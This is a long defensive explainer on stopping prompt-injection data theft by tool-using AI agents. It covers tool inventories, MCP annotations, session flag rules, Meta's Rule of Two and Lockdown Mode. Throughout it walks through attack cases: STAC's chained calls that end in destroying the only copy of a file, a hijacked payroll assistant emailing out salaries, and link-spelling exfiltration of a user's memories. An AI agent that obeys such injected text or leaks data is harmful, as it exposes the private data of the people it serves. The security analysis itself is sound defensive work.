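In *STAC*, Li, He and colleagues (2025) built attacks from calls that look harmless one at a time. One model planned a chain of two to six calls in which only the last did any damage. Another ran each call in a simulated environment and repaired those that failed. A third invented a conversation history by writing user requests that would naturally lead to the earlier calls. Finally, a model playing the user had up to three turns to get the agent under test to make the last call.

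In one of the chains, the agent compresses a document, deletes the original as a duplicate and then deletes all compressed files, which destroys the only remaining copy. The team made 483 chains that worked when run. The average success rate across eight models was 91.2%. When a judge model scored the attacker's requests one at a time, it rated fewer than 2% of them as harmful.

The result applies only partly to read-then-send chains, because the attacker wrote to the agent as the user, which someone with a hijacked account could do, and didn't inject text into anything the agent read. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1, so the 91.2% doesn't show how often the attack would succeed against the best current models. The success rate was 35.5% against GPT-4.1 with real file and browser tools, where the attacker also knew less about the environment.

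Much of the attack's success didn't depend on the chain, either. In 390 of the cases, Li and colleagues also tried a single request for the harmful result, without the invented history. That request worked 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack. The history therefore added at most about 22 percentage points, some of which may have come from the extra turns.

Telling GPT-4.1 to weigh the harm of each call in light of the whole conversation reduced the attack success rate on the first turn from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third turn it was back up to 86.7%. Instructing an agent to consider the history is a poor substitute for a rule in the host's code, which an attacker can't get around by persuasion.

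*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that enforces rules from outside the model. The system records an agent's calls and uses that history to check the next call against rules such as "validate a result before another tool uses it". A check on one call can't enforce that rule, because the violation is a missing earlier step. On 152 labelled agent runs, the system caught 95.8% of the runs that broke a rule, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score, which combines those two figures, was 15.8 points higher than the strongest alternative's. The alternatives included two systems that judge single actions.

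The most direct test of whether a check needs to connect calls comes from Ravindran and Deochake (2026), in *ToolGuardian*. They wrote 20 scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with several steps, and a set of rules that decided all 20 correctly. Then they removed the rules that connect a *source*, such as a read of sensitive data, with a later *sink*, such as a message to an outside service. The remaining rules still got all 12 single-call scenarios right but only 4 of the 8 longer ones. All four errors were unsafe workflows that the system now allowed.

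Twenty scenarios are few, and Ravindran and Deochake designed them together with the rules, so the perfect score with the full set means little. The comparison is more informative because only the rules changed. In one workflow they trace, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. The task permits both actions. The system blocks the workflow solely because the read comes before the update and nobody has approved that flow of data.

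## Listing what every tool can read, let in and send out

To apply the two-bit rule, the host needs a list of which tools bring in untrusted content or private data and which can send something out. One wrong entry can defeat the rule. If whoever wrote the list marked `read_inbox` as a source of private data but forgot that strangers can write to the inbox, *u* would stay at 0 in the theft session, and the host would allow the `send_email` call that leaks the salaries.

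### Four questions about each tool

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, recommends keeping an inventory of approved tools with the expected effect of each, and reviewing them both alone and in combination. To catch read-then-send chains, the inventory has to answer four questions about every tool:

1. Can it return private data?
2. Can it return text that an outsider wrote or altered?
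3. Can its arguments or effects reach an outsider?
4. Can it store something that a later session will read?

The first three cover the lethal trifecta. The fourth matters because both bits start at 0 in a new session, even though a note saved in an earlier session may contain private data or an attacker's text.

| Tool | Private data | Outsider's text | Reaches an outsider | Stores for later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
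| `read_inbox` | yes | yes | no | no |
| `read_file` | yes | no, if only staff can add files | no | no |
| `fetch_page` | no, if it can't open internal sites | yes | yes | no |
| `send_email` | no | no | yes | yes, by writing to the manager |
| `save_note` | no | no | no | yes |

The "yes" in the last column for `send_email` is easy to overlook. A prompt-injected assistant could email further instructions to the manager's own address, and `read_inbox` would return them in a later session as a message from the manager.

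The answers should describe what a tool can do with the access it has, not what people normally use it for. Where nobody knows, "yes" is the safer answer, but it can make the host block legitimate actions. If the drive has a folder where clients upload documents, `read_file` can return an outsider's text. A single call then sets both bits, and the host blocks the auditor's file as well as the theft.

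### Every route to a theft

Two of the assistant's tools can read private data, two can let in outsiders' text and two can send data out, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to complete the trifecta within one session.

| Private data from | Attacker's text from | Data leaves through | Tools needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_inbox` | `read_inbox` | `send_email` | 2 |
| `read_inbox` | `read_inbox` | `fetch_page` | 2 |
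| `read_inbox` | `fetch_page` | `fetch_page` | 2 |
| `read_file` | `fetch_page` | `fetch_page` | 2 |
| `read_inbox` | `fetch_page` | `send_email` | 3 |
| `read_file` | `read_inbox` | `send_email` | 3 |
| `read_file` | `read_inbox` | `fetch_page` | 3 |
| `read_file` | `fetch_page` | `send_email` | 3 |

The payroll theft is the sixth row. In the first four rows, one tool has two roles. In the fourth, for example, the assistant fetches a hostile page, opens the salary file, and then fetches a second web address that contains the salaries.

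Those four rows use only three pairs of tools: `read_inbox` with `send_email`, `read_inbox` with `fetch_page`, and `read_file` with `fetch_page`. Every three-tool row contains at least one of these pairs, so keeping the tools in each pair apart blocks all eight routes. If outsiders can add files to the drive, the number of routes rises to twelve, and `read_file` with `send_email` becomes a fourth dangerous pair.

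`save_note` can combine two individually safe sessions into an attack, even though it doesn't appear in the table. One session reads the inbox and saves a note, and another loads the note and sends an email. To catch this, the host has to store the values of *u* and *p* with the note and restore them when a later session loads it.

### Roles that are easy to miss

A web search sends its query out of the organisation, as in the Notion attack. How much that matters depends on who receives the query, because an attacker can't normally read a search company's records but can read those of their own server. Naming the recipient in the third column is therefore more useful than writing "yes". A fetch sends data out even if the page doesn't exist, because the server can still record the requested address.

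Data can also leave through channels that aren't tools. In the Copilot Cowork attack, it left when Teams displayed a message with remote images. The inventory therefore needs a row for every window that shows the agent's output, such as a chat panel, a mail program or a document editor. A window that loads images from outside addresses should be listed as able to send data out.

A shell, which runs any command the agent writes, can read files, download pages, upload data and leave files for later, so it gets four yeses and completes the trifecta alone. In a March 2026 post on tool annotations, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes an attack that combined a hostile calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine. The project calls the code tool the linchpin and warns that a single injected instruction could make any agent with an unrestrained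 shell leak data. If the payroll assistant had such a shell, the rest of its inventory would hardly matter. The company could change the shell's answers only by restricting which files and network addresses its commands can reach.

### What MCP annotations record

MCP lets a server attach *annotations* to each tool, including four true-or-false hints about its behaviour. These look like a ready-made inventory. *v2026_07_28*, a reference page for MCP's official Python library, defines them for the July 2026 version of the protocol.

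| Hint | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool doesn't modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | true |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating the same call has no further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | it may interact with outside entities, as a web search does | true |

The second and third annotations apply only to tools that aren't read-only. By default, a tool without annotations counts as one that may destroy data and reach outsiders.

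None of the hints covers private data, and `openWorldHint` doesn't separate whether outsiders' text can come in from whether data can go out. A developer could truthfully mark both `read_inbox` and `fetch_page` as read-only and open-world, even though `read_inbox` supplies private data and `fetch_page` can send it out. Setting `openWorldHint` to false doesn't answer the fourth question either, because the library's example of a closed-world tool is a memory tool.

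An accurate `readOnlyHint` can make a theft easier. The Model Context Protocol post gives the example of a client (the part of the host that talks to MCP servers) skipping the confirmation dialog for a read-only tool. `fetch_page` changes nothing in the company's systems, so the hint would be accurate, but the agent could still use the tool to send out the salaries in a web address without anyone seeing a dialog.

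GitHub and OpenAI staff have proposed more annotations, covering trust and sensitivity. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which describes the work of a group formed to review such proposals, listed this proposal as a draft in April 2026. The July version of the protocol still has only the four hints and a display title.

Many servers don't supply even those annotations. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a census of 98,291 tools on remote servers in the official MCP registry, of which 26.0% had no annotations. One publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and filled in all four hints for each. Without that publisher, the share with no annotations rises to 47.2%. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, sampled 400 servers that users install on their own machines. Of the 194 that started and offered any tools, 122 had no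 annotations on any of them. A host that applied the cautious defaults to all these unannotated tools would treat many harmless ones as outward channels.

### Why a server's description isn't proof

A server can annotate a tool as read-only and still delete the user's files. The Model Context Protocol specification's *Tools* page (2026) therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, a rule still in place in late November 2026. When the annotations were first proposed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that it couldn't trust. The compromise was to call every annotation a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

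An accurate description can also go out of date. The specification allows a server's list of tools to change, and OpenAI warns that an update may give a read-only connector a write action or a new destination. It advises companies to keep new actions switched off until their owner has reviewed them. The host can save a copy of each tool's definition at review and disable the tool if the definition changes. That won't catch a supplier who changes a tool's code but not its definition.

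Good test results for a defence often depend on tools being described correctly. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, built two separate systems for controlling tool calls, and each blocked all 18 attacks in a scripted test while completing all 25 legitimate tasks. But Liu assumes the code connecting each tool declares its permissions and effects accurately, and leaves dishonest declarations out of the test. Liu notes that the claims made for ChainCaps, a system that limits where data may go as it passes between tools, also cover only tools whose descriptions can be trusted.

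A company can enforce some of its answers about what a tool can do. If the server behind `read_file` runs on a machine with no route to the internet, it can't send data to an outsider, whatever its supplier wrote in the annotations. The Model Context Protocol post recommends network controls or sandboxing (running a program in a restricted environment) for anyone who needs a guarantee. The annotations can still help a reviewer decide which tools to examine first.

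### Refusing a combination before the session starts

Once the inventory is complete, the host can refuse a dangerous combination of tools before the model reads anything. This check needs no record of the session, and no wording in a hostile email can make the agent use a tool it doesn't have.

Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes a design with three filters for choosing an agent's permissions:

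1. A fixed table gives the most that each department's agents may hold.
2. A trained classifier reads the user's request and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs.
3. A set of combination rules removes permissions that are dangerous together.

The policy of Noyan's fictional company forbids combining `database_read` with `email_send_external` or `http_request`. If a task seems to need both kinds of access, the host keeps the database and removes the permission to send data out. The rule applies whether or not the agent will read untrusted content, so it is stricter than the trifecta requires. But it is not enough by itself. An agent with `email_read` and `email_send_external` still has the same dangerous pair as the payroll assistant, and removing `http_request` achieves little if the agent can run code with network access.

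Nobody has yet shown how well these rules work. Noyan evaluated only a dataset of 600 invented office requests, intended for training the classifier. A language model labelled each request with the permissions it needs, and a single reviewer relabelled 60 of them without seeing the model's answers. Agreement over 688 decisions was 0.917 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), and rose to 0.967 after the same reviewer settled the disagreements. Noyan deliberately left the combination rules out of the labelling, so this result doesn't measure whether the rules stop thefts or how much work they block. Noyan leaves a comparison of agents with none, one, two and all three of the filters to future work.

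The dataset did show how easily a policy can forbid ordinary work. In the first version, 46 requests needed a permission that the department wasn't allowed to have, and almost all of them were reasonable. One correction gave data analysts `http_request`, because they add live outside data to their reports. The combination rule would take it away again whenever a report also used the company's database. Noyan acknowledges a similar problem with internal web addresses, which a rule based only on permission names can't distinguish from public ones.

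For the payroll assistant, the host would have to keep the three dangerous pairs apart. It could start a session with `read_file` and `send_email` to send the auditor's file, or with `read_inbox` and `read_file` to summarise the day's mail. But it couldn't let the assistant read an email and answer it in the same session. Someone also has to choose the tools in advance, and a request like "deal with anything that needs doing" doesn't show which ones the job will take. Noyan's classifier has this weakness too, because it reads only the opening request. If the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another tool, it has to stop, unless the host gave it too many tools at the start.

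### Splitting one agent into two

The company could instead run two agents with fewer tools each. A *reader* would get `read_inbox` and `read_file`, and a *sender* would get `fetch_page` and `send_email`. This is the only way to split the four reading and sending tools that keeps every dangerous pair apart. An attacker's email can reach the reader, but the reader can't send anything out, and the sender can't read the salaries.

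Suppose the accountant writes to ask for a corrected March figure. The reader agent can find the figure and draft a reply but can't send it, and the sender agent can send a reply but hasn't seen the question or the file. If the host automatically passes the draft to the sender, which has two outward channels, the sender receives private data along with any instructions the attacker got into the draft. Together the two agents complete the trifecta, although neither one's tool list shows it. Sharing `save_note` between them would have the same effect.

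The manager gains little by pasting the draft into the sender's session, because the same text still reaches that session. Checking the draft and sending it from an ordinary mail program is safer. The host could also let the reader choose only from a few fixed messages, such as an acknowledgement that the email has arrived, and have ordinary code send the chosen one to an address the manager has approved. This keeps the attacker's text out of the reply, but it also means the reply can't include the corrected figure. With the split, the company therefore loses automatic replies to any question whose answer is in the files. The manager also has to decide which agent to use for each task and repeat to one agent information the other already has.

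## Choosing and writing a rule for the whole session

Splitting the assistant in two takes away its automatic replies in every session, even when no outsider's text has appeared. A session rule lets the assistant keep all five tools and blocks some of them only after the assistant has read something that makes them dangerous. The two-bit rule is one example, but a company could also choose a stricter rule that needs less information, or one that blocks reading instead of sending.

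### Three rules built from two flags

The bits *u* (untrusted content) and *p* (private data) work as flags that a tool result can set to 1 and nothing in the session can clear. With them, the host can enforce any of three rules:

| Rule | The host blocks a call if |
|---|---|
| Egress lock | the tool can send data out and *u* = 1 |
| Two-bit rule | the tool can send data out, *u* = 1 and *p* = 1 |
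| Read lock | the tool returns private data and *u* = 1 |

The *egress lock* closes every outward channel once the agent has read untrusted content. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a broad version. After the agent reads outside content, it can still summarise, classify and analyse, but the host denies high-risk actions or holds them for approval. Those actions include sending messages, running shell commands and writing to trusted memory. *Silent Egress* (2026) proposes similar treatment for fetched web pages, and counts a page's title and metadata as untrusted along with its text.

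### The six orders of reading and sending

A theft within one session needs an untrusted read, a private read and a send. If each is a separate call, the three can come in six orders.

| Order of calls | Theft possible | Egress lock blocks | Two-bit rule blocks | Read lock blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrusted, private, send | yes | the send | the send | the private read |
| private, untrusted, send | yes | the send | the send | nothing |
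| untrusted, send, private | no | the send | nothing | the private read |
| private, send, untrusted | no | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| send, untrusted, private | no | nothing | nothing | the private read |
| send, private, untrusted | no | nothing | nothing | nothing |

A theft is possible only if the agent reads both private data and untrusted text before the send, because the model can't send data it hasn't read or obey text it hasn't seen. The two reads can happen in either order, and the two-bit rule blocks a send only after both. The egress lock also blocks a send made before the agent has read anything private.

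The read lock fails when the agent reads the private data before the attacker's text. The salaries are then already in the context window, so the attacker doesn't need another private read, and the lock doesn't limit sending.

It also fails on the payroll assistant's inbox. The host allows the first `read_inbox` because *u* is still 0, and the assistant can then email out the manager's correspondence. The company could add a second restriction that blocks untrusted reads once *p* is 1, but the host would then have to refuse `read_inbox` altogether, because that one call sets both *u* and *p* to 1.

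### Five tasks for the payroll assistant

To compare the drawbacks, suppose the manager gives the assistant five tasks, each in a new session with both flags at 0. Suppose also the worst case, in which the assistant obeys any hostile text it reads and tries to send out whatever private data it can reach.

| Task | Calls it needs | Egress lock | Two-bit rule | Read lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the mail | `read_inbox` | done, theft stopped | done, theft stopped | done, theft succeeds |
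| Answer a supplier | `read_inbox`, `send_email` | lost, theft stopped | lost, theft stopped | done, theft succeeds |
| Compare the salary file with pay data on the web | `read_file`, `fetch_page`, `fetch_page` | lost, theft stopped | lost, theft stopped | done, theft succeeds |
| Research new tax rules on the web | `fetch_page`, `fetch_page` | lost, theft stopped | done, theft stopped | done, theft stopped |
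| Email the salary file to the auditor | `read_file`, `send_email` | done, no attack | done, no attack | done, no attack |
| **Total** | | 3 tasks lost, 4 of 4 thefts stopped | 2 tasks lost, 4 of 4 thefts stopped | 0 tasks lost, 1 of 4 thefts stopped |

The two web tasks show how the rules affect `fetch_page`, which is itself an outward channel. The first fetch goes through under every rule, because *u* is 0 when the host checks it. The page then sets *u* to 1, and the egress lock refuses the second fetch, so the assistant can read only one web page per session, too few for most research. The two-bit rule refuses the second fetch only if the session also contains private data.

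The read lock stops a theft only in the tax research session. That session contains nothing private, so the hostile page has to get the assistant to open the salary file, and the host blocks that call.

The two-bit rule stops the same four thefts as the egress lock and loses one fewer task, so it is the better default for this assistant. The egress lock is worth considering where the host can't reliably tell which data is private, because it doesn't use *p*. It also prevents some harm other than theft, such as a hijacked assistant sending phishing emails from the manager's account, which the two-bit rule would allow in a session with *u* = 1 and *p* = 0.

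Both rules block the reply to the supplier, which may be the task the manager wants most. Allowing such replies requires an exception, such as one for messages the manager has approved.

Tests on real agents suggest that a strict rule can block even more ordinary work than it does in these five tasks. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, ran a GPT-4o agent on AgentDojo under a policy that blocks consequential calls once the context contains untrusted content. The attack success rate fell from 14.1% to 0.6%, but the completion rate for ordinary tasks also fell, from 83.7% to 33.2%. This policy covers more than sending, so an egress lock alone should block fewer ordinary tasks. A newer model wouldn't necessarily do much better, because the host would refuse the same calls.

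### What the two-bit rule guarantees

The two-bit rule guarantees that the host never runs an outward call that the model wrote with both untrusted content and private data in its context. The host sets each flag no later than it delivers the corresponding material to the model, and nothing clears the flag afterward. Both flags are therefore already set (*u* = *p* = 1) when the host checks such a call, so the host refuses it.

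The argument doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so it holds even if an attacker chooses every call. It does depend on five conditions:

1. Both flags start at the right values.
2. The inventory correctly lists what each tool can bring in and send out.
3. Every outward channel passes through the host's check.
4. The host sets the flags before the model receives the material, and the agent can't change them.
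5. Only a fresh context window returns a flag to 0.

Condition 3 is the easiest to break by accident, for example by adding a tool that runs on someone else's server. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) blocks outgoing network traffic by default in its design for agents on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs in containers across many machines. If the payroll host did the same, a tool that bypassed the check still couldn't reach an unapproved address.

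The guarantee does not rule out every leak of private data. With *p* = 1 and *u* = 0, the assistant can still email the salaries to the wrong person by mistake. The rule also fails to stop some deliberate leaks.

### Setting the flags correctly

**Starting values.** Private data may be in the context before the agent calls any tool. In July 2026 Willison described an attack by Ayush Paul on Anthropic's Claude chat, which had access to memories of the user's past conversations. Anthropic had restricted the chat's web tool to addresses the user had typed or its search tool had returned, but Paul found that it would also follow links on pages it had already fetched. He built a site with a link for each letter and got the model to spell out private details by choosing which links to follow. The attack revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from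 following links on fetched pages.

If the memories are part of the prompt, an attack like this involves no read call for a read lock to block. The two-bit rule then works only if the host starts *p* at 1, which makes it identical to the egress lock. A developer who wants to keep web research available should therefore leave salaries and personal details out of the payroll assistant's standing instructions.

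The host should also set *u* whenever the user uploads a file or pastes in text from elsewhere, since the hostile text in the Notion attack arrived as an upload. If the user's own request contains private data, *p* should be 1 from that point on.

A model can request several tool calls in one reply. If it requests `read_inbox` and `send_email` together while both flags are 0, the email can't contain anything from that inbox result, because the model wrote both calls before either ran. But if the host delivers the inbox result before updating the flags, it may check the model's next call against the old values.

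This is more likely when several agents run at once. The monitor built by Palumbo and colleagues waits to decide on a call until its record includes everything that could have influenced that call. The payroll host can use a simpler method: check calls one at a time and set the flags when it allows a reading call, without waiting for the result. This sometimes blocks a harmless send in the same batch, but it ensures that the flags are set before the next call is checked.

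**Sub-agents.** An agent may pass part of its task to another agent with its own context window. *OpenAgentFlow* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an accounting agent reads payroll data, a finance agent puts it into a budget report, and a sales agent sends the report to a customer. If each agent started with clean flags, the host would detect nothing wrong with the sales agent's email.

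A sub-agent therefore has to start with its parent's flags, and when the parent receives the sub-agent's answer, it has to take on any flags the sub-agent has set. The reader and sender agents from the earlier split could then no longer complete the trifecta between them, because the sender would receive both flags with the reader's draft. Keeping a single pair of flags for the whole task is simpler and at least as safe, though it blocks more calls. Chen and colleagues keep the shared state outside the agents and don't rely on the agents' reports of where data came from.

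If a tool is missing from the inventory, the host should assume it has all three capabilities or refuse to run it until someone has reviewed it.

If a tool reads and sends data in one call, the host should treat *p* as already set when it checks the call. Suppose the company added `share_file`, which emails an outsider a link to a document. The document would never enter the context window, so *p* could still be 0 when a hijacked assistant used the tool. If such a tool can also download instructions and act on them within the same call, as a shell can, the host has to treat *u* as set too.

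**Resets.** Starting a fresh context window justifies clearing the flags if nothing from the old session carries over. Summarising a long conversation to save space doesn't justify it, because the summary may repeat the attacker's instructions or the salaries. For the same reason, *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* doesn't let the model declare its own output safe. Without a new context, its design restores the blocked actions only after a check outside the model, such as validation by ordinary code or explicit approval.

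The design also keeps marks on stored files across sessions. It attaches them to the underlying file, since an agent might otherwise remove a mark by renaming the file. It puts notes the model writes for long-term memory in a separate store that later sessions don't load automatically. Ordinary code moves a note into trusted memory only if the note fits a fixed format with no room for free-form instructions. In the payroll example, `save_note` could keep "preferred report format: PDF" this way, but not a paragraph copied from an email.

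The paper reports that these measures blocked every attack it had demonstrated without disrupting legitimate work. It gives no task counts for the second result, so a company can infer little from it about how many false blocks to expect.

### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta published a rule for developers that applies the same reasoning to a wider range of harm. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

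- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Meta says an agent should have no more than two of these three in one session until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. If a task needs all three without starting a fresh context window, the agent should not work autonomously and needs human approval or another reliable form of validation.

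Meta's example is Email-Bot, an assistant that reads a user's inbox and sends replies. A spam email tells it to collect the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. Meta gives three ways to prevent this:

| Properties kept | Change to Email-Bot | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | it processes mail only from trusted senders | the attacker's text never reaches it |
| A and C | it has no sensitive data, as in a test environment | there is nothing worth stealing |
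| A and B | it sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | the stolen data can't reach the attacker |

Only the last of these works for an assistant that must read mail from strangers, and it means using either the fixed recipient list or an approval step.

An agent can also change its pair of properties during a session. In Meta's example, the agent starts with A and C to browse the internet, then makes a one-way switch and loses the ability to communicate when it accesses internal systems. The two-bit rule makes this switch automatically. After a web search, *u* is 1 and the assistant can still send. When it opens the salary file, *p* becomes 1 and the host closes the outward channels. Switching back would require a fresh context window, because the salaries stay in the old one.

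Property C covers changing or deleting things as well as sending data out. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed this because the lethal trifecta covers only data theft. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled each pair of properties "safe", because an agent with A and C can still do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can act only where it can't cause serious harm, such as in a sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

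*Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a commentary on Meta's post of the same name, raises three practical problems. The first is how a developer can separate untrusted spam from private mail in the same inbox. The flags don't solve this, so `read_inbox` sets both at once. The second is whether changing state includes writing to the agent's own scratch pad. For the payroll assistant it should, because whatever `save_note` stores can influence a later session. The third is that Meta's suggestion of filtering a coding agent's sources by author may not work, since most code changes carry no signature to prove who wrote them.

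Meta calls the rule a supplement to ordinary precautions, such as giving an agent as little access as possible. It says a design can follow the rule and still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode restricts outward channels from the start of a chat, before any untrusted content arrives. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations in February, and the company began extending it to personal accounts in June. It is meant for people with unusual security needs, and OpenAI says most users don't need it.

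According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, the setting turns off agent mode and deep research, which carries out long web investigations. It also stops ChatGPT from downloading files for analysis and retrieving images from the web, and users from giving network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor. ChatGPT can still browse the web, but only through cached pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network.

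With cached browsing, `fetch_page` would return only copies that the host already held. It would still bring in untrusted content but could no longer be used to send data out, so the payroll assistant could do both web tasks under either sending rule. The assistant would lose one task instead of three under the egress lock, and one instead of two under the two-bit rule. However, cached pages may be missing or out of date, which matters when the manager needs this month's tax rules.

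Hostile text can still enter a session in Lockdown Mode. Users can upload files, and OpenAI says an instruction in a file or cached page may make an answer wrong. Memory also stays on, so private data may be present from the first message.

The main remaining risk of data theft comes from connected apps. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and any app writes that conflict with its protections. In managed workspaces, administrators choose which apps to allow, and OpenAI ranks the choices by risk. It advises against using untrusted apps at all, and against writing through a trusted app if an attacker might see the result. It rates reading through a trusted app as medium risk, because the app may supply the data an attacker wants.

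Personal users can turn the setting off for a single chat and back on. If a user turned it off after uploading a hostile file, the outward channels would reopen with the attacker's text still in the context window. A session rule would keep them closed. The setting also doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that it prevents all data leaks.

Willison approves of the design because it doesn't rely on a model to make the security decision. He also infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't give robust protection against a determined attacker.

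### Testing a session rule on known attacks

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tested a related rule that forbids certain pairs of actions in a session. A gateway outside the model assigns each tool an action type, such as reading or sending externally. If the session already contains one action from a forbidden pair, the gateway denies the other.

A ban on reading and then sending is stricter than the two-bit rule because it applies even if no untrusted content has appeared. It would block the auditor's file unless someone had declared, before the session started, that the task needed both actions.

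Muruaga ran the rule on two public sets of attacks. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases, of which 544 attempt data theft and 510 direct harm. Agent Security Bench (ASB) has 400 attack tools, half labelled stealthy and half disruptive. For each case, Muruaga gave the rule the session's history and checked whether it blocked the attacker's call, without running a model.

For comparison, Muruaga simulated a *high-water mark*, in which the host records the highest sensitivity of anything read in the session and blocks external sends after a sensitive read. This is close to a rule that uses *p* alone.

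| Share of attacks that got through | Forbidden pairs | High-water mark |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft | 0.0% | 1.7% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 60.4% | 59.2% |
| ASB, stealthy | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| ASB, disruptive | 0.0% | 60.0% |

The two rules performed almost equally well against data theft. Neither did much against direct harm, because in most of the remaining cases a single permitted call does the damage and the history doesn't help. The large difference on ASB is probably weak evidence of how well the rules stop theft, because a rule about sensitive data isn't designed to stop disruption. Muruaga also cautions that the simulation is simpler than the system it imitates, so it may exaggerate the difference.

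These results depend on complete lists. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair, 39.9% of the InjecAgent thefts got through. All the stealthy ASB attacks that got past the rule used two tools for exporting data, which the classifier had labeled as writing instead of sending. With the right label, an existing forbidden pair would have blocked these attacks.

A host that refused every call would also get a perfect score on these attack sets, so a separate test is needed to measure how much the rule interferes with legitimate tasks. Muruaga's full system reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion on AgentDojo by an average of 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 when a simulated person approved calls that lacked only approval. The system also makes several other checks, such as whether an action fits the declared task, so the forbidden pairs account for only part of that loss.

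Muruaga also tested the worst case by inserting the attacker's call into AgentDojo sessions after the first legitimate call. The system reduced the share of data thefts that succeeded from 75–100%, depending on the type of task, to zero. But an attack that read data in one session and sent it in another still succeeded, because the gateway's record covers only one session.

### Writing the rule in a policy language

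A developer can write the two-bit rule as a few lines of ordinary code. A policy language becomes useful when there are many rules, or when someone other than the developer has to review them. Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE, a monitor that reads its rules in Datalog, a language first developed for querying databases. For the payroll assistant, the two-bit rule could look like this:

```
Untrusted(e) :- Result(e, "read_inbox").
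Untrusted(e) :- Result(e, "fetch_page").
Untrusted(e) :- DependsOn(e, x), Untrusted(x).

Private(e) :- Result(e, "read_inbox").
Private(e) :- Result(e, "read_file").
Private(e) :- DependsOn(e, x), Private(x).

Outward(a) :- Call(a, "send_email").
Outward(a) :- Call(a, "fetch_page").

Deny(a) :- Outward(a), Untrusted(a), Private(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The first line marks an event *e* as untrusted if it is a result from `read_inbox`. The third line also marks an event as untrusted if it depends on an untrusted one. The last line denies a call that can send data out if it depends on both untrusted content and private data. Deleting `Private(a)` from that line turns the rule into an egress lock.

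FORGE records what each event depends on. It treats everything the model writes as depending on all the messages the model received, so for a single agent these lines have the same effect as the two flags. When several agents exchange messages, the marks follow the messages, so the developer doesn't have to copy flags between agents. Marking the opening system message as private has the same effect as starting *p* at 1, since everything the model writes later depends on that message.

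Palumbo and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on a GPT-4.1-mini agent that had to summarise a document and email the summary. In the attack version, the document contained instructions to send top-secret files to an outsider. The agent sent the files in all five trials when it had only a written warning in its prompt, and in none when the rule was in place. With the rule, it still completed the harmless version every time. Five trials are few, but a rule enforced in code should give the same decision whenever the facts are the same.

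*LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) expresses history with three operators. PREVIOUS refers to the last relevant event, ONCE to any earlier event, and SINCE to a condition that has held since some event. The two-bit rule needs only ONCE, because it forbids an outward call if untrusted content and private data have each appeared earlier in the session. A policy author can limit an operator to a time window, but shouldn't here, because a one-hour window would in effect clear the flags while the text was still in the agent's context.

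The policies are written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Sankar and colleagues proved that the program's decisions match the formal meaning of its rules. The proof doesn't show that a policy is the right one or that the recorded facts are true.

LeanGuard also treats missing or malformed data as an error and denies the call. Suppose a rule allows sending if the session has not contained untrusted content. If the log is incomplete, a simple program may find no record of such content and allow the call.

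In tests on DTap, a set of prompt injection attacks, LeanGuard reduced the success rate from 22.3% to 3.8% for attacks hidden in material the agent read. However, the agents had permission only to read, and their success rate on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Success on the telecom tasks, which needed no writing, didn't change.

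## Tracking each piece of data instead of the whole session

The two-bit rule blocks the payroll assistant's reply to a supplier even if the reply contains only a delivery date. The host has recorded that private data and untrusted content entered the session, but not whether either went into this message. To let the reply through safely, the host needs a record for each piece of data. It can keep that record with *labels*, which are marks that travel with data and show where it came from or where it may go. Marking data by its origin is also called taint tracking.

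### Why labels spread to everything

In an ordinary program, labels can be precise because the code shows which inputs go into each result. If a program adds two salaries and doesn't use a third, the total needs only the labels of the first two.

A language model leaves no such record. Suppose the assistant has read forty emails and the salary file, and then writes "Thanks, Tuesday suits me." The wording doesn't show whether the sentence is an honest answer to one email or a signal that an attacker's email told the model to send. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking labels through a language model an open problem. For now, a cautious system has to give the model's output every label on its input.

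Labels therefore accumulate, which security researchers call *label creep*. The note about Tuesday gets the salary file's label, and so does anything another agent writes after reading the note. If the assistant reads everything into one context window, labels on separate pieces of data soon block the same calls as the two flags did.

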